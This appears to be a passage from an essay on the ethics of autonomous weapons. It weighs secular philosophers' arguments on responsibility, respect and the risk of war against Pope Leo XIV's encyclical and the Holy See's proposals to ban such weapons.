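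Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not mature enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller think the comparison defeats his argument. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings. Adults who give a weapon to someone unfit to use it are at least negligent, and the same is true of those who deploy an unfit machine.

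They accept that a smaller responsibility gap remains. If engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Likewise, regulators may license a malaria drug knowing that a few patients will hallucinate. A licensed weapon might attack one civilian for every hundred combatants without anyone being to blame, provided no higher standard was morally required. Müller (2016) says in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that we live with such gaps in civilian life and have no reason to think them intolerable in war.

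This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could ever be responsible, but it is less useful for deciding who is at fault. Regulators learn whether a drug is safe enough by counting side effects among thousands of patients. To judge a weapon this way, they would need reliable counts of the civilians it had killed, which are hard to obtain in a war. As Simpson and Müller expect, the enemy will also learn how the weapon recognises its targets and change tactics, so test results may soon be out of date. Without good figures, a commander could dismiss every wrongful death as an acceptable malfunction.

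### Howard's virtuous machines

Don Howard wants to build machines that learn, even though they make the responsibility problem harder. He rejects a ban in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022) and explains his alternative in a shorter version, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023). He agrees with Arkin that a weapon should behave better than the average soldier, not perfectly. Arkin's design would stop a weapon from firing unless the attack satisfied every rule programmed into it. Howard thinks that such a weapon would not have bombed the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in 2015, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected buildings. That would have worked only if someone had entered the right coordinates before the flight.

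Howard accepts that programmers can't write a rule for every situation, so he turns to virtue ethics, which understands morality as good character and habit. He proposes that engineers combine Arkin's rules with neural networks trained to develop habits of moral response, much as parents bring up children. The Pope rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents". Arkin objects that operators couldn't reliably predict what a trained network would do, and that the network couldn't give a proper justification afterwards. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their explanations are often rationalisations.

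That reply overlooks the threat of punishment, which restrains soldiers and Baker's mercenaries but not a neural network. Responsibility has to fall on the people who trained and deployed the network, and they can truthfully say they didn't foresee what it would do. Sparrow also denies that good behaviour amounts to virtue. He argues that understanding why murder is a great evil requires a whole network of moral and emotional responses, which a machine would lack unless it were a full moral agent. Howard could give up the word "virtuous" and still claim that the training makes weapons safer, but engineers would have to test that claim. Virtue ethics can also count against autonomy, since soldiers who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the habit of making them. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this kind of loss "moral deskilling".

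Howard's policy doesn't depend on his account of virtue. It builds on Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Howard wants experts to specify what an autonomous weapon must be able to do for each job. Britain's Brimstone missile needs only to tell tanks from cars within a set area, while a robot guarding a checkpoint needs much finer judgement. States would demonstrate the weapons in realistic tests and might file certificates with the UN or the ICRC. Howard concedes that states sometimes carry out these reviews carelessly, or avoid them by calling a weapon a minor modification of an old one. That excuse is easier to make for an autonomous weapon, because an update can change how it behaves without changing its hardware.

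Howard's view of the building case is harder to work out. The robot that kills two civilians does worse than the soldiers, so it seems to fail his benchmark. But he counts the safety of one's own troops as a moral gain and calls minimising death and suffering the ultimate goal, which could favour sending the robot. The robot that kills 0.5 civilians meets the benchmark, but would then have to pass a review for clearing buildings.

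### Respect for the people targeted

All these defences concern harm to people the army should not attack, whereas Sparrow's later argument concerns enemy fighters, whom it may lawfully kill. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat people as persons in whatever we intentionally do to them. A soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant at least acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that this relationship between killer and victim is missing when a machine makes the decision. On this view, the improved robot is no better than the original, because both kill fighters without that relationship.

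Sparrow then finds a serious difficulty in his own argument. The argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing, but a robot that is not a moral agent looks more like a tool of the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know exactly whom it will kill, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. If respect is possible when firing the missile, a weapon's autonomy alone doesn't rule out respect.

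Sparrow falls back on convention. He argues that people share an understanding of what counts as disrespect, as they do about the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no pain but is still wrong, partly because of what it expresses. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to killer robots, and argues that using them treats people "like vermin". He admits that relying on convention makes the case for calling the weapons "evil in themselves" much weaker than critics might like, but still thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

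Simpson and Müller had already replied to this kind of argument. People were once reluctant to use supermarket self-checkouts, and soldiers might once have thought artillery disrespectful, but familiarity changed their attitudes. If robots become part of ordinary life, being killed by one may seem no more insulting than being killed by a shell. This prediction is plausible, though people can also get used to things they were right to object to. Because Sparrow's argument depends on convention, it gives campaigners a reason to act early, before use of the weapons weakens that convention.

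Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to find a firmer basis. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine has no such understanding, so a soldier can't pass the permission to kill on to it. On this account the wrong doesn't depend on opinion polls, but the argument requires a tacit contract with surprisingly specific terms. The three don't say whether the wrong would outweigh the lives that such weapons might save.

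### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

Arkin treats passion as the main danger in war. Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst killing has been dispassionate. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged troops to treat almost any villager as a suspect. In the later drone campaign, standards for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

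Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons intensify this kind of killing by degrading both the targets and the operators. In their view, software reduces targets to patterns in data, leaving out much of what might show that they should not be attacked. Operators defer to a system they barely understand, concentrate on procedure and have fewer occasions to ask whether an attack is right. Renic and Schwarz accept Baker's point that people remain in charge of these weapons but call it incomplete, because it ignores how working inside such a system affects people's judgement. They explicitly deny that using autonomous weapons is morally equivalent to the genocides they discuss.

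Their examples show the danger of quotas and routine, but humans chose the targets in all of them, so putting a person back in control would not remove that danger. Howard adds that drone operators often watch people for hours and get to know their families, and that many suffer trauma as a result, which suggests they are not indifferent. Renic and Schwarz partly agree, noting that the dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers. If so, stricter rules for approving targets might be a better remedy. Their argument does give a reason to distrust the figure of 0.5 civilians, which assumes that commanders will send the robot only where they would have sent soldiers. Once a raid puts none of their own troops at risk, commanders may order more raids on weaker evidence.

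### Whether the weapons make war likelier

Governments could be tempted in the same way. Sparrow argues that robotic weapons will make war more likely because leaders need not fear deaths among their own troops. He adds that this also applies to remotely piloted aircraft, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would remove only part of the temptation. Simpson and Müller call the objection serious and leave it unresolved. Müller thinks the weapons would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with the remote-controlled ones that states already have.

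Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could prevent wars. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments wanted to help but feared that sending troops would start a war with Russia, so they sent weapons instead. Wood thinks autonomous weapons would have let them do more without joining the fighting. Ukraine could have left autonomous anti-tank and anti-aircraft systems to hold one part of the front while its outnumbered soldiers fought elsewhere. It could also have placed them twenty kilometres inside its border before the invasion and announced that they would attack any force that came that far.

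Arming a victim of aggression is a real alternative to entering a war, and the rule of last resort requires governments to look for alternatives. But the benefit comes mainly from supplying weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. Wood's examples of effective aid, a British and Swedish anti-tank missile and a Turkish drone, were not fully autonomous. An aggressor can also buy autonomous weapons.

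Wood also doubts that fear of casualties does much to keep the peace. He says the United States could defeat most Caribbean countries with almost no losses but refrains for political, economic and moral reasons, while Russia has kept fighting despite enormous losses. The Caribbean example is awkward because the United States invaded Grenada, one of the countries he names, in 1983, though it did not annex the country. Neither case covers governments that want to fight but worry about how voters will react to the deaths.

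In discussing humanitarian intervention, Wood describes a government that the fear of casualties kept out of a justified war. After 19 American servicemen died in Somalia in 1993, the United States stayed out of Rwanda the following year, during a genocide that killed at least half a million people. Wood grants that autonomous weapons would make such interventions more likely, and welcomes this. But the fear of casualties can presumably keep countries out of unjustified wars too. Wood expects the additional wars to be almost exclusively humanitarian, but gives little reason to think that governments would be so selective.

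The answer also affects Simpson and Müller's comparison between a robot and the soldiers who would otherwise have gone in. If the government would not have risked soldiers, there would have been no attack, and the robot's 0.5 civilian deaths have to be compared with zero.

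## How the Vatican applies the Catholic just war tradition

The worry that robots will make wars too easy to start is also part of the Catholic case against them. Catholic teaching allows governments to use armed force only for defence. Paragraph 2309 of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, lists four conditions that must all hold at once. The damage the aggressor is doing must be "lasting, grave, and certain". Every other means of stopping it must have proved impractical or ineffective, which is the rule of last resort. The defenders must have a serious prospect of success, and fighting must not cause greater evils than the one it is meant to end.

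That last condition is a kind of proportionality, but it concerns the war as a whole and not a single attack. Later paragraphs of the Catechism cover conduct in war and require soldiers to treat civilians, the wounded and prisoners humanely. Those responsible for the common good decide whether a war meets the four conditions, using what the Catechism calls "prudential judgment." In this tradition prudence is a virtue, the ability to see what is right in a particular case, and people develop it through practice. Thomas Aquinas devoted an article to the prudence of soldiers. This helps explain why Vatican diplomats talk about virtue and conscience, while Arkin talks about error rates.

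### Leo XIV's argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal papal letter on doctrine, which Catholics should take very seriously although it is not infallible. The letter is about AI in general, and Leo doesn't treat the technology as bad in itself. In paragraph 183 he grants that it can help protect civilians.

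In paragraphs 197 to 200, he demands "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, partly because weapons that are easy to deploy undermine last resort. He also warns that AI will make conflict faster and more impersonal, and turn defence into "threat prediction". Acting on such predictions would also be hard to reconcile with the Catechism's first condition. If software forecasts that a neighbouring state will probably attack next month, the damage is not yet certain, and a government that strikes first because of the forecast can hardly call it defence in the strict sense.

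Leo's central objection to letting machines decide to kill is intrinsic. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, an explainer from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, quotes Leo as writing that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". A machine can only calculate, so if an army leaves a lethal decision to one, nobody makes the moral judgement that the decision requires. Leo concludes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

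Howard, who wants to train weapons in moral habits, would deny that machines can only calculate. Baker can accept that they only calculate and still reject the Vatican's conclusion, because he thinks the commander has already made the judgement by launching the weapon.

In paragraph 199, Leo says that invoking a generic ethics is not enough and that people must establish "concrete criteria for discernment". He wants humans to keep control, and he wants decisions to be traceable so that investigators can find out who was responsible. He also calls for an international framework, because one country's restraint won't stop an arms race.

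### Whether Leo abandoned just war theory

A sentence in paragraph 192 drew more attention than all of this. Leo wrote that, "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", just war theory has too often served to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated". He added that humanity has better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.

Many readers thought Pope Leo had abandoned just war theory. A Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *Pope Leo declares 'just war' theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026), said he had upended a teaching in use since at least the fifth century. Aleteia's *The pope says just war theory is over* (2026) called his statement a considered judgement from within the tradition. Other Catholics were unhappy with the apparent change. *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory*, published on the Catholic site Word on Fire, described it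 as a step away from both Church history and Leo's own Augustinian formation, and Lawler (2026) expressed dismay in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*.

Three Catholic scholars, Tobias Winright, Edward Feser and Gregory Reichberg, think this reading is wrong. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, Winright points out that Leo applies last resort, proportionality, just cause and the immunity of non-combatants to AI weapons within a few paragraphs of the disputed sentence. Leo also complains that people are eroding the ethical principles that used to limit war, which suggests he doesn't consider those principles obsolete. Feser, whom Winright quotes, thinks "outdated" refers only to uses of the theory that would permit force for purposes other than strict defence. Reichberg told Katolsk.no (2026), a Norwegian Catholic site, that one has to ask what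 the encyclical means by "war". If it means a way for states to settle disputes, then fighting off an invasion isn't war in that sense, and Leo can reject just war while permitting defence.

Leo had recent reason to complain that just war theory was being misused. According to the Jesuit magazine America, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both invoked the theory against the Pope's remarks about leaders who "launch bombs", without considering its principles.

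He also presented the sentence as reaffirming something earlier popes had said. Lawler quotes Pius XII, who declared in 1948 that the theory of war as "an apt and proportionate means of solving international conflicts" was out of date. That supports Feser, because Pius was rejecting war as an instrument of policy. Francis is harder to reconcile with Feser's view. In *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) he wrote that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria, and in a footnote that we no longer uphold Augustine's concept of just war. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), a Spanish news report, Cardinal Michael Czerny said while presenting Leo's encyclical in Sofia in November 2026 that the Pope considers just war theory superseded.

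The milder reading still seems better. A right to self-defence is of little use without some way to tell defence from aggression, and any test for that will look much like paragraph 2309. Winright and four co-authors argue similarly in The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) that the word "outdated" doesn't excuse anyone from asking when self-defence permits force. But even the milder reading may change Catholic teaching, because a foreign army sent to stop a genocide, as Wood wishes had happened in Rwanda, might not be acting in self-defence "in the strictest sense".

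Leo's argument about machines requires only that killing in defence of a country calls for moral judgement. Both readings allow that, so his argument doesn't depend on who is right.

### The Holy See's proposals

The Holy See, the Church's central government, takes part in arms talks under international law and was asking for a ban on autonomous weapons long before Leo became pope. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that in November 2018 its representative, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, urged governments in Geneva to act before such weapons became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare". In June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

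Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, turned this into a request from the Holy See to the experts in Geneva that August. He called for a binding treaty and, until states agreed on one, an immediate moratorium on developing or using the weapons. He also cited growing public concern, or "conscience publique". The phrase recalls the Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in war even where no specific rule does. Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines the Vatican's case through this clause. The clause gives the Holy See a legal argument that non-Catholics can accept, though it depends partly on public opinion, as Sparrow's argument from convention does.

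In another statement that year, the Holy See welcomed Guterres's proposal for a treaty by 2026 prohibiting weapons that operate "without human control or supervision". In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) said it strongly supported a binding prohibition by that date, and in September it repeated the call for a moratorium. On 30 October 2026, shortly before the deadline, Leo encouraged states to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*).

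The Holy See's position paper for the November conference was more precise than Leo's appeal, and possibly narrower. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Holy See asked for a moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons but a specific prohibition only on those that "target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". A treaty would regulate the rest, as InfoVaticana explains. The Red Cross has a similar scheme, and the ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) connects the two through their shared objection to treating a person as a thing to process.

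The Holy See's rule on accidental casualties is stricter than proportionality, which tolerates some expected civilian deaths. Under its wording, an army could not use an autonomous weapon if it expected any accidental deaths, even where the law would let a pilot bomb the same target. Baker objects to this kind of double standard.

The other rule's scope depends on what "target" means. The Phalanx gun, firing at an incoming missile, would presumably be legal. The Harop is harder to classify because it homes in on radars, which may have crews. If attacking a crewed vehicle or radar counts as targeting human beings, the treaty would leave armies with little more than weapons against missiles, drones and unattended equipment. Otherwise, they could keep most of the weapons Baker uses as examples. None of this wording became part of a treaty, since the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate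 binding rules.

### Craig Albert's case for military AI

Some Catholics who agree with the Pope about autonomous weapons think he is too suspicious of military AI in general. Albert (2026), a convert to Catholicism who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, takes this view in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*. He accepts that no one should use fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make lethal decisions. But he doesn't think just war theory is outdated, because aggressors still exist and fighting them sometimes prevents more harm than refusing to fight.

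Albert distinguishes autonomous weapons from AI that assists people, which could identify targets more accurately, estimate damage to nearby buildings, or warn a crew that civilians have just gathered around the target. He argues that if democracies gave up such tools, they would give an advantage to governments that don't share the Christian belief that every person bears God's image, and vulnerable people would suffer as a result. He admits there is not enough evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties in practice, and says the wars in Gaza and Iran strengthen the Pope's warning.

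Albert therefore wants five legally binding safeguards: meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review, and democratic oversight. He wants Congress to fund military AI programmes only if the Pentagon shows that it meets them. He criticises the Pentagon for moving in the opposite direction. Its revised targeting doctrine reportedly describes systems in which AI would start an action and a human would monitor it, whereas previously a human would have started it.

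Albert presents his main disagreement with Leo as a choice between pausing military AI and governing it tightly, but he isn't certain that the Pope wants a pause. The Holy See's moratorium covers lethal autonomous weapons, and Albert rejects those weapons too. For the tools Albert defends, Leo asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints", which Albert notices may leave room for his proposal. They disagree more clearly about what AI will do to the people who use it. Leo fears that people will come to see violence as unavoidable, something that "needs only to be optimized". Albert worries about officers who approve strikes mechanically under time pressure, which suggests that what Leo fears could happen even when a human makes the final decision.

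The best Catholic reply to the argument from precision concedes most of that argument's factual claims. In *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales (CBCEW) accepts that autonomous weapons may hit their targets more precisely, kill fewer civilians and reduce the role of fear and vengeance. It still insists on human supervision, because decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight. It quotes the Holy See's view that these qualities are "neither replaceable nor programmable", even though imperfect people may apply them badly in the heat of war.

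This reply has a consequence that the bishops don't discuss. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it means that some people die who could have lived. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes such restraint as accepting avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". The well-known Catholic answer is that one may not do evil so that good may come of it. But this meets the objection only if leaving the decision to a machine is itself evil, which the Church's opponents deny.

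### Performance and conscience

Arkin, and largely Simpson, Müller and Howard, treat discrimination and proportionality as standards that a weapon meets or fails by what it does. On this view, a weapon applies the rules well enough if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would and doesn't burden anyone unfairly. The Holy See holds that applying the rules requires "unique and irreplaceable human virtues", according to InfoVaticana's account of its November paper. If a gunman walks out of a farmhouse with his hands up, and a drone doesn't fire because its software recognises the surrender, Arkin would say that the drone obeyed the rule of discrimination. On the Vatican's view, nobody decided to spare the man, and he was lucky that the software classified him correctly.

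Balestrero explained the difference using Francis's distinction between the "choices" machines make by technical means and the decisions people make, which take account of values and duties as well as outcomes. The distinction is more persuasive for proportionality than for discrimination. It is hard to see what conscience adds to telling a tank from a bus. But proportionality has no agreed scale, so engineers can at best train a machine to reproduce the verdicts of experienced officers, and somebody still has to decide whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it will cause.

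Vatican diplomats sometimes also use arguments about how autonomous weapons would perform. In an earlier paper, reported by Catholic Review, they warned that a self-learning weapon might "deviate" and attack non-combatants to maximise its efficiency. An engineer could address this by preventing the weapon from learning during operations, as Baker says designers mostly do. *Jus in Bello*, a chapter in the collection *Just War Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a position between the Vatican's and Baker's. It argues that AI could improve both discrimination and proportionality, but that AI used in combat is never "just another weapon" and that the human role needs constant reconsideration.

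Baker usually replies that gunners firing back at an enemy battery don't consider their victims as individuals either. This reply has less force against the Vatican than against most critics, because the Vatican also objects to many existing weapons. In its May 2025 statement, the Holy See called for an end to landmines and cluster munitions and to the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. This position is consistent, but governments that rely on artillery are unlikely to accept it. The position also doesn't cover a battery in open country, where Catholic teaching has never required gunners to know whom they are shooting at.

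The two sides differ on last resort mainly in their predictions. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) quotes the Vatican's representative saying that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, "the burden of responsibility" disappears. The November paper adds that opposing forces' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and cause rapid escalation. Müller and Wood doubt that the weapons would make war likelier. Sparrow points out that remotely piloted drones create the same temptation to go to war. This is a problem for a ban on autonomous weapons alone, but less of one for Leo, who wants constraints on all military AI.

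Renic (2026), who works at UNSW Canberra, as Baker does, shares the fear that AI will crowd out human judgement, so the dispute is not simply between Catholics and secular philosophers. Renic's paper, *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, applies just war principles to the use of AI in decisions about whether to fight.

Baker and the Holy See both insist that a human being must be responsible, and Leo's demand for traceability is close to what Baker's Canberra group wrote into its Guiding Principles. They disagree about when that person must exercise judgement. An officer might check that the villagers have left an area of ten square kilometres, then send a munition to search it for armoured vehicles for the next hour. She has signed the order and will answer for the result. For Baker this can be enough, if the area and the time limit give her control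 appropriate to the risk. The Holy See asks for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), and doesn't want armies to separate decision-makers from the human cost of conflict.

Whether the officer meets that standard depends on which decision counts as the lethal one. She decided to attack any enemy armour in the area, with time to think and probably with more care than an exhausted operator approving his fortieth target of the night. The munition's software then decided that these particular people should die. Leo's phrase "the recognition of the other as a person" suggests that he means the second decision. But the Holy See is willing to regulate some autonomous weapons instead of prohibiting them all, which implies that an officer's judgement before launch may sometimes be enough, at least for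 attacks on objects.
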